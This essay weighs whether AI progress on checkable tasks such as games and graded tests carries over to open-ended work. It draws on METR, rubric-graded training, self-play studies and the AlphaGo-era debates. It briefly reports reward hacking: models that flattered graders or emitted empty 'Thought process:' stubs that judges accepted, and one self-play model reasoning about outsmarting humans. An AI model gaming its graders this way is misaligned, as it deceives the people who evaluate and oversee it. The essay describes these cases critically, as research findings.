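METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at checkable tasks, largely because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

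*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for evidence that models do worse on the less checkable tasks within METR's main set and found almost none. Only one trait, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, had a barely significant effect, and only on a single measure. But software could grade every task in that set, so the analysis couldn't compare checkable work with work that has no check.

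### Tasks from OpenAI's staff

Companies can also measure how well AI does the work they give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance is uneven. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check.

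In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap is enormous. He compares horizons at an 80% success rate. An extrapolation from METR's data gives 26.7 hours for the leading models at the start of September, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks. He also calculates that the gap is growing. He argues that mechanically graded tests favour clearly defined tasks over messy real work.

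The general point is sound, but the factor of 133 is fragile. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks people give an agent may be impossible. If 15% are, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. A modest share of impossible tasks can therefore greatly shorten the 80% horizon while affecting the 50% horizon much less. METR's figure here is also estimated from a general index of AI capability rather than measured directly.

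### A delay or a lower plateau

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three levels of work at the company. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced employees receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Work at the first level is usually easy to check, while work at the third can hardly be checked at all. Anthropic uses its internal data to examine Claude's progress at each level.

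In June 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord disagreed with Anthropic about where this leads. He argued that AI's skill at less checkable work might plateau below its skill at checkable work, instead of reaching the same level some years later.

The two possibilities look alike for a long time. Suppose success rates on checkable tasks have been 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in successive years, while those on other tasks have been 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The second group could be two years behind and go on to reach 60% and then 80%, or it could level off at, say, 45%.

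The improvement in METR's test-design task fits either view. Ord's view is plausible because training with a reward improves only what the reward measures and other work that needs the same skills. An agent that gets better at debugging will run more experiments successfully, but it may learn little from debugging about which experiments are worth running. However, none of the results so far shows improvement levelling off.

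Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning makes poor use of extra computing power, and that much of its benefit comes from teaching models to think for longer. Training is a one-time cost, but longer thinking costs money every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve, but points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. If training on checkable tasks improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer, it is less likely to give them better judgement.

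### Marking guides and model judges

Developers can try to build checks for more kinds of work rather than wait for skills to carry over. One approach is to write a marking guide for each question, as an examiner does for essays, and have a language model apply it to the answers. The question might be one that a user asks a medical chatbot about chest pain.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
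|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user when to call an ambulance | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | 2 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | No |
| Recommends aspirin without asking about allergies | −3 | No | Yes |
| Score out of 8 | | 6 | 4 |

Training can use these scores as rewards in the group formula. With partial marks, eight bad answers will rarely get the same score, so the model can learn even from a question it can't answer well.

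In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model this way on medical questions. It scored roughly 30% better on HealthBench, a medical test, than a model trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. HealthBench also uses marking guides, with more than 48,000 criteria that doctors wrote, so the result partly shows that training with marking guides improves scores on a test that uses them. It is weaker evidence that the model would give patients better advice.

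Scoring guides take a lot of work to write, and models learn to exploit them, as they do other scores. Zenan Huang and colleagues (2025) found that their model had begun to open its answers with flattery and praise its own work, which raised its scores. They had to add criteria to stop this. A guide also covers only what its author thought of. If no criterion penalises length, a model answering a medical question can list every possible illness and collect the points for the right one.

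Without a guide, the judge relies on its own standard of quality. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4's choices between two chatbot answers matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that model judges tended to favour longer answers, and that swapping the order of two answers could change the verdict.

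Training makes such flaws more serious because the model has thousands of chances to find them. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues noticed that a model in training had stopped solving problems and was writing only short openings such as "Thought process:". The judge, whose job was to compare each answer with the correct one, marked many of these as right. Several leading models, when used as judges, also accepted a lone colon as a correct answer. The researchers largely fixed this by training a judge on such empty answers, much as KataGo's developer trained the program on known attacks.

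### Problems that a model sets itself

A language model can also write its own questions, which partly makes up for the missing opponent. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model writes programming puzzles and solves them. For example, it writes a short program and an input, then tries to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct output, so nobody has to supply it.

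When the model sets a puzzle, its reward depends on how often it then solves it:

reward for setting a puzzle = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

The reward for a puzzle is the share of the model's attempts that fail, except that it is 0 if they all fail. A puzzle solved in two attempts out of eight therefore has a reward of 0.75. This keeps the puzzles difficult but solvable. A model with 7 billion parameters gained about 5 percentage points on programming tests and 15 on mathematics tests without any human-written practice questions. The researchers noticed alarming reasoning in another model, including a stated aim of outsmarting humans, and concluded that such training still needs supervision.

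Absolute Zero needs no human questions, but it still relies on a computer to check answers by running code. A model can also train without this check by treating its most common answer as correct. If five of eight attempts give 12, each of those five earns a reward. In 2025 Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found that this method at first worked about as well as training with real answers. With longer training, performance collapsed because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right.

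### Training language models on simple games

Games have a scorer and an opponent, so language models could practise on them directly. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such practice would improve models' reasoning in general. One model played both sides of three games: tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game, and Kuhn poker, in which two players each bet on one card from a three-card deck. The model wrote out its reasoning before every move and was rewarded only for the final result.

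Moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, so Liu and colleagues kept a separate running average of the reward for each game and side, and subtracted it from each result. If the first player averages 0.4, a win for that side counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A win for the second player, who averages −0.4, counts as 1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and after 200 training steps was producing empty thoughts, which the researchers call "thinking collapse".

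They tested the trained models on eight sets of exam questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The table shows the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating a larger model's Kuhn poker games | 37.4% |
| Imitating a larger model at all three games | 39.7% |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 43.4% |
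| Self-play on all three games | 44.5% |

Self-play took 400 training steps of 128 samples each, far less practice than AlphaZero had. The researchers looked for kinds of reasoning that appeared in both the games and the mathematics answers, and found working through cases one by one, calculating expected values and recognising patterns. Poker plausibly teaches a model to weigh outcomes by their probability. Training against fixed opponents failed because the model learned to exploit their particular habits, whereas in self-play its opponent kept changing.

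Other models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved by only 2 percentage points. The three models that gained 8 points or more had not had this training, so part of their improvement may have come from learning to lay out an answer properly.

Another reason for caution about the Qwen results is that an earlier Qwen mathematics model improved even when Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded its answers at random in 2025. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Training probably brought out a habit the Qwen model already had, such as reasoning in computer code. Something more seems to have happened in SPIRAL, because the runs against fixed opponents also had game rewards but failed.

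All eight sets of questions have answer keys, so SPIRAL didn't test the models on work without a check. Even if the whole gain is real, it is evidence only that skill can carry over from one kind of checkable task to another.

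## How sceptics and optimists read victories in games

Sceptics and optimists can agree on every fact about a game-playing program and still disagree about what its victory means for AI in general. Much of their disagreement is about how likely the victory was if broadly capable AI is near, and how likely it was if such AI is far away. If these probabilities are almost equal, the victory is hardly evidence for either view.

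### Two updates from one victory

Suppose that before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a sceptic and an optimist each gave a 10% chance to the claim that AI would be able to do most human mental work within 20 years. Call this claim "near" and its opposite "far". After AlphaGo wins, Bayes' rule gives

chance of near = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

where *a* is the probability of the win if near is true, and *b* is its probability if far is true.

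| | Win if near (*a*) | Win if far (*b*) | Chance of near after a win | Chance of near after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.95 | 0.80 | 12% | 3% |
| Optimist | 0.90 | 0.30 | 25% | 2% |

Sceptics and optimists barely differ on *a*. They disagree almost entirely about *b*, how easily a program could win at Go in a world where AI stays narrow. The sceptic expected a program to become Go champion anyway, so a win raises the estimate only from 10% to 12%. But the sceptic should take a loss seriously, because it would cut the estimate from 10% to 3%.

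Optimists can overstate their case by counting related victories as independent evidence. Three independent wins, each three times as likely if the optimists are right, would raise the probability of their view from 10% to 75%. But once AlphaZero's method had mastered Go, wins at chess and shogi were likely whether or not the optimists were right, so they add little evidence. Wins at poker and StarCraft were harder to predict from Go because those games hide information from the players.

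The timing of a win can also be evidence. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that AlphaGo won a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. That surprise is a good reason to choose a low *b*, because few people who thought AI was far off would have predicted a win in 2016. However, the experts may have been wrong only about Go.

### Why sceptics discount the victories

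Domingos's argument is the simplest: games are so unusual that a method can win at them whatever the state of AI elsewhere, which makes *b* high. He told Quanta Magazine that he wasn't sure AlphaZero's ideas "generalize readily". As a warning about goals outside games, he offered Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's match, to engage people in conversation. Tay discovered that racist insults were engaging, as Domingos put it, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. (Users had also been teaching it the insults on purpose.)

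DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that people had built a great deal into it. In his account, the abilities of any mind or program depend on four things: its built-in algorithms, the formats in which it represents the world, the knowledge it starts with, and its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. But DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaGo Zero tree search, the rules, a network design suited to Go, and a way to exploit the symmetry of the board. They left the symmetry out for chess, which also took human knowledge. One of the researchers, Fan Hui, had been European Go champion.

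Marcus concluded that AlphaZero's success showed only that its machinery was enough for two-player zero-sum games with no chance or hidden information. He thought other problems would need other machinery, and that playing the board game Diplomacy, for example, would require an understanding of people's intentions.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argued that people who hear about a program's *performance* at one task wrongly assume it has the *competence* that a person would need for it. This kind of inference works well with people. Somebody who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park will also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption without knowing any of this. Brooks also argued that a good human player can adapt to a small change of rules, but Deep Blue or AlphaGo could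 not. Agents later failed on altered versions of Breakout and Pong, which supports his argument.

This habit can also be explained in terms of *b*. A person without general intelligence has almost no chance of becoming a chess champion, so winning a championship is strong evidence of general intelligence in people. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that could have served for many other things. A program can reach the same level without those abilities.

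Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. He argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by giving it built-in knowledge or more data. For example, a program could play a video game well by storing a vast number of game situations, each with a good action, and always copying the action from the situation most like the current one, but it would be no better at learning anything else.

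OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, had 45,000 years of practice. That is more than 13,000 times the roughly 3.3 years a professional would get by playing ten hours a day for eight years. Chollet points out that players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat the program within days of OpenAI opening it to the public.

But the stored table is a poor model of AlphaGo Zero. The program's millions of training games covered only a tiny fraction of the possible Go positions, whose number Hassabis puts at 10^170. Most positions in a real match are new to the program, so its network must generalise a good deal within Go. Chollet allows for this by distinguishing such local generalisation from the ability to handle a new kind of task. His main claim still holds, that we can't judge how well a system would learn a new task from its score on a known one without knowing how much training data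 and built-in knowledge produced that score.

### AlphaGo Zero and the foom debate

Optimists tend to care less about a program's victory than about how little it needed to win. AlphaZero used one method for three games and had no human examples. The Go program improved when it discarded centuries of accumulated human knowledge, which optimists take as evidence that strong play does not depend on that knowledge.

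Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used this result in a long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for one AI system improving so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expects progress to come from many firms, each adding specialised parts and knowledge of its own field, while Yudkowsky expects a better basic design to matter much more.

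Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the debate. A single laboratory had discarded all human knowledge of Go, simplified its program, and surpassed every human player after three days of self-play. Two years earlier, no program had come close to beating a professional. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress, because it went further in his direction than he had expected.

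After AlphaGo's second game against Lee, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that a game against a superhuman machine might look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. Lee then won the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that AlphaGo's loss had partly invalidated his account.

Hanson had already argued in *How Different AGI Software* that large single innovations are rare and that most value comes from many small ones. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a new general tool, but compared it to older tools, such as methods for sorting lists, that are also superhuman at their tasks. Programmers mostly solve problems with complicated combinations of these tools, and he saw no sign that one more would change this. He expected tools like AlphaGo Zero to appear now and then, whether general AI was near or far off.

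Hanson has the stronger argument in this exchange. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a program doesn't need human knowledge of Go, but everything people know about Go follows from its rules, so a program can rediscover it by playing. Nobody can find out which drugs damage the liver that way. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and asked Hanson's side to state openly its assumption that the world contains many facts an AI can't absorb quickly. That was a fair request, since language models later absorbed a great many such facts from text.

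### Whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), four reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, made the most ambitious claim to draw on AlphaZero. In *Reward is enough*, they proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward. A squirrel that tries only to avoid hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it buried them, and some social skill to mislead thieves. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might learn enough language to predict a mess and enough tact to get children to make less of one.

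Silver and colleagues used AlphaZero as their example. Go researchers had studied openings, local tactics and endgames separately, with a different objective for each, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero had one reward, for winning, and learned all three as parts of a whole. Silver and colleagues expected richer environments to produce further abilities, and perhaps general intelligence.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputed the idea that a single number is enough to serve as a reward. Go has one clear objective, but most decisions involve several that conflict. Silver and colleagues had already argued that a reward can be a weighted sum of objectives. A hypothetical dinner menu for the kitchen robot shows how a weighted sum can go wrong.

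| Dinner | Taste | Health | Equal weights | 70% taste, 30% health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Boiled kale | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Bean curry | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The robot will never cook the curry, because under any weights either chips or kale scores at least 5. A family that wants every dinner to be tolerable on both counts would always choose the curry.

The designers could fix this by rewarding the lower of the two scores, which is also a single number, so the example counts only against weighted sums. Vamplew and colleagues make two other points that are harder to answer. First, some people put safety strictly first, accepting no loss of it for any gain in speed, and in general no single number can represent that ordering. Second, priorities change. If a doctor tells the family to eat more healthily, a robot that has learned about taste and health separately can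 adjust at once, while one that has learned only the total must start again.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines a related, older claim, that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single reward. It works out the conditions that a person's preferences must meet for the claim to hold. Evidence from biology also complicates the idea of a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites findings that individual dopamine neurons carry different reward signals, though they were long thought to broadcast the same one in the brain.

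A second group of critics made a more damaging complaint, that the hypothesis offers little to test. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Silver and colleagues allow that the necessary algorithm may not exist yet and that the environment must be rich enough. If an agent fails to become intelligent, its developers can always blame the algorithm or the environment, so no failure would count for much against the hypothesis. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero's success can't count for much in its favour. *Reward is not enough* (2022) concludes more modestly that maximising reward has proved powerful in a limited class of applications, which fits the evidence better.

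By 2025 the optimists had begun to argue from language models. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit these models with "a sweeping level of generality" gained from human text, but argue that the next gains will come from agents that learn mostly from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes their reason, which is that in mathematics, coding and science, AI is close to the limit of what it can learn from human data.

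Richard Sutton had made a broader version of this case in a 2019 essay on what he called the "bitter lesson" of AI research. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, he argued that the biggest advances come from methods that use a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of Marcus's advice.

### How the predictions turned out

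| Claim | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft is beyond the reach of AI for now (Quanta Magazine) | February 2018 | AlphaStar beat a leading professional that December |
| AlphaZero's techniques may soon help with protein folding (DeepMind's team, in Quanta Magazine) | February 2018 | AlphaFold succeeded in 2020, without self-play or tree search |
| One system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either alone (Marcus) | January 2018 | MuZero played both in 2019 without built-in rules, but with tree search and a learned model |
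| AlphaGo and AlphaZero have found no use outside board games (Chollet) | November 2019 | DeepMind adapted the method to matrix multiplication in 2022 and to formal proofs in 2024 |
| Image-labelling systems can't answer simple questions about Frisbee (Brooks) | September 2017 | Language models that accept images can |
| Reward in rich environments could produce language and general intelligence (Silver and colleagues) | 2021 | Broad language ability came from predicting text, with reinforcement learning added afterwards |

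Several of the sceptics' statements were accurate descriptions of their time, but anyone who took them as forecasts would soon have been wrong, within ten months in the case of StarCraft.

The sceptics' explanations have held up better than their examples. AlphaZero's method was later applied beyond board games, but to problems with exact rules and an automatic score. The 2022 program, AlphaTensor, treated the search for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers as a single-player game that rewarded using fewer steps. A proof checker judged AlphaProof's attempts. Domingos could reasonably say that these are the problems most like games.

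Marcus has a mixed record. Tree search was still part of MuZero, and Cicero, the program that plays Diplomacy, needed a model of how people behave, as he had expected. But he also listed ten things he thought AI might need built in, including ideas of objects, cause and effect, and sets. In a debate, the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun said none of them had to be innate. Language models have since come to handle a very wide range of tasks without engineers building in most of that list, although they are trained on far more words than any child hears.

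Optimists were right that learning and search would reach serious mathematics, but they mostly expected breadth to come from agents acting in increasingly rich worlds, and it came first from models trained on text. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis now says that such models will form the backbone of any future general AI. He also says there that language models couldn't play chess even to an amateur's standard. Skill at games and breadth had each appeared without the other, since AlphaZero could play superhuman chess but do almost nothing else.

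So someone who raised their estimate from 10% to 25% after AlphaGo's win looks shrewd a decade later, but perhaps for the wrong reason. A better reason would have been that the win relied on cheap computing and large neural networks, which also contributed to the later language models. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Quanta Magazine that the game programs used decades-old strategies with "just more computation being thrown at it". AlphaGo's win was a sign of how powerful computing and neural networks had become, even though its training method wasn't what enabled AI to handle a broad range of tasks.

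Events have also partly supported each side of the foom debate. Simple network designs generalised much further than Hanson's view suggests, and further than Yudkowsky says he expected. But they did so by absorbing human knowledge accumulated over centuries, the resource Hanson had emphasised, and several leading companies have stayed close together.

### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

In 2011 IBM's Watson easily beat Ken Jennings, a record-breaking champion of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson interpreted clues in English, including wordplay, searched a large store of documents and chose a single answer. Doctors also search documents and weigh what they find, so IBM adapted Watson to recommend cancer treatments, in a system called Watson for Oncology.

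Watson's victory didn't carry over to medicine. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before clinical use. In 2018 the health publication Stat obtained internal IBM documents that described some recommendations from a separate product, Watson for Oncology, as "unsafe and incorrect". IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell much of its Watson health business.

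Yoshua Bengio, who had collaborated with the Watson team, told Quanta Magazine that the quiz questions needed little common sense and that understanding a medical article was much harder. *Jeopardy!* answers were also easier to score than cancer treatments. IBM had many old clues with their correct answers from decades of the show, whereas cancer specialists disagree about treatment and a patient's outcome may take years to emerge. Doctors at one New York hospital trained Watson for Oncology largely on invented patients, so it learned to match those doctors' preferences, which were a proxy for what would help a real patient most.

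Watson didn't learn by self-play, so its failure is weak evidence about AlphaZero's method. It is much better evidence for Brooks's warning. Viewers had watched a machine do something that takes a well-read person, so it was natural to suppose it could do a well-read person's job.

### Positions in 2026

In his retrospective ten years after the match, Hassabis traces both DeepMind's scientific work and its main language model, Gemini, back to AlphaGo. He calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. He expects general AI to need a combination of Gemini's models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

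Hassabis would test such a system by asking it to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than to win games or even solve hard problems. He told James Manyika, a Google executive, that another test would be to train an AI only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He also wanted consistency, because the models of the time could solve Olympiad problems but still fail at elementary mathematics when someone rephrased a question.

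These are good tests in terms of *b*. A narrow program could win at Go, but it would be very unlikely to derive general relativity from the physics of 1910, so a success would greatly change even a sceptic's view. A new game is harder to judge. A program could measure how many levels of skill it supports, but people took centuries to find out how deep Go is, and there is no agreed way to score elegance.

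The best-known sceptics now accept that AI will be powerful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call it transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Two of them had already compared it with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate how capable AI will become from how quickly it will change anything, two questions that people often merge, and they think organisations, laws and habits will set the pace of change. If AI designs drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find safe ways to shorten them.

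They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, the process central to Yudkowsky's original argument. But they object that most tests of this ability use tasks with easily checked results, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. Their main evidence comes from their earlier experiment, in which AI agents wrote two papers and expert reviewers rejected both.

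Two rejections at a single point in time are evidence of a gap, but they can't show that it is growing. METR's test-design task is slight evidence that it isn't, since within a year its staff went from rating the best models clearly below their bar to rating them borderline. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiments regularly with newer models. If the papers keep being rejected while scores on checkable tasks keep rising, the case for a growing gap will be much stronger.
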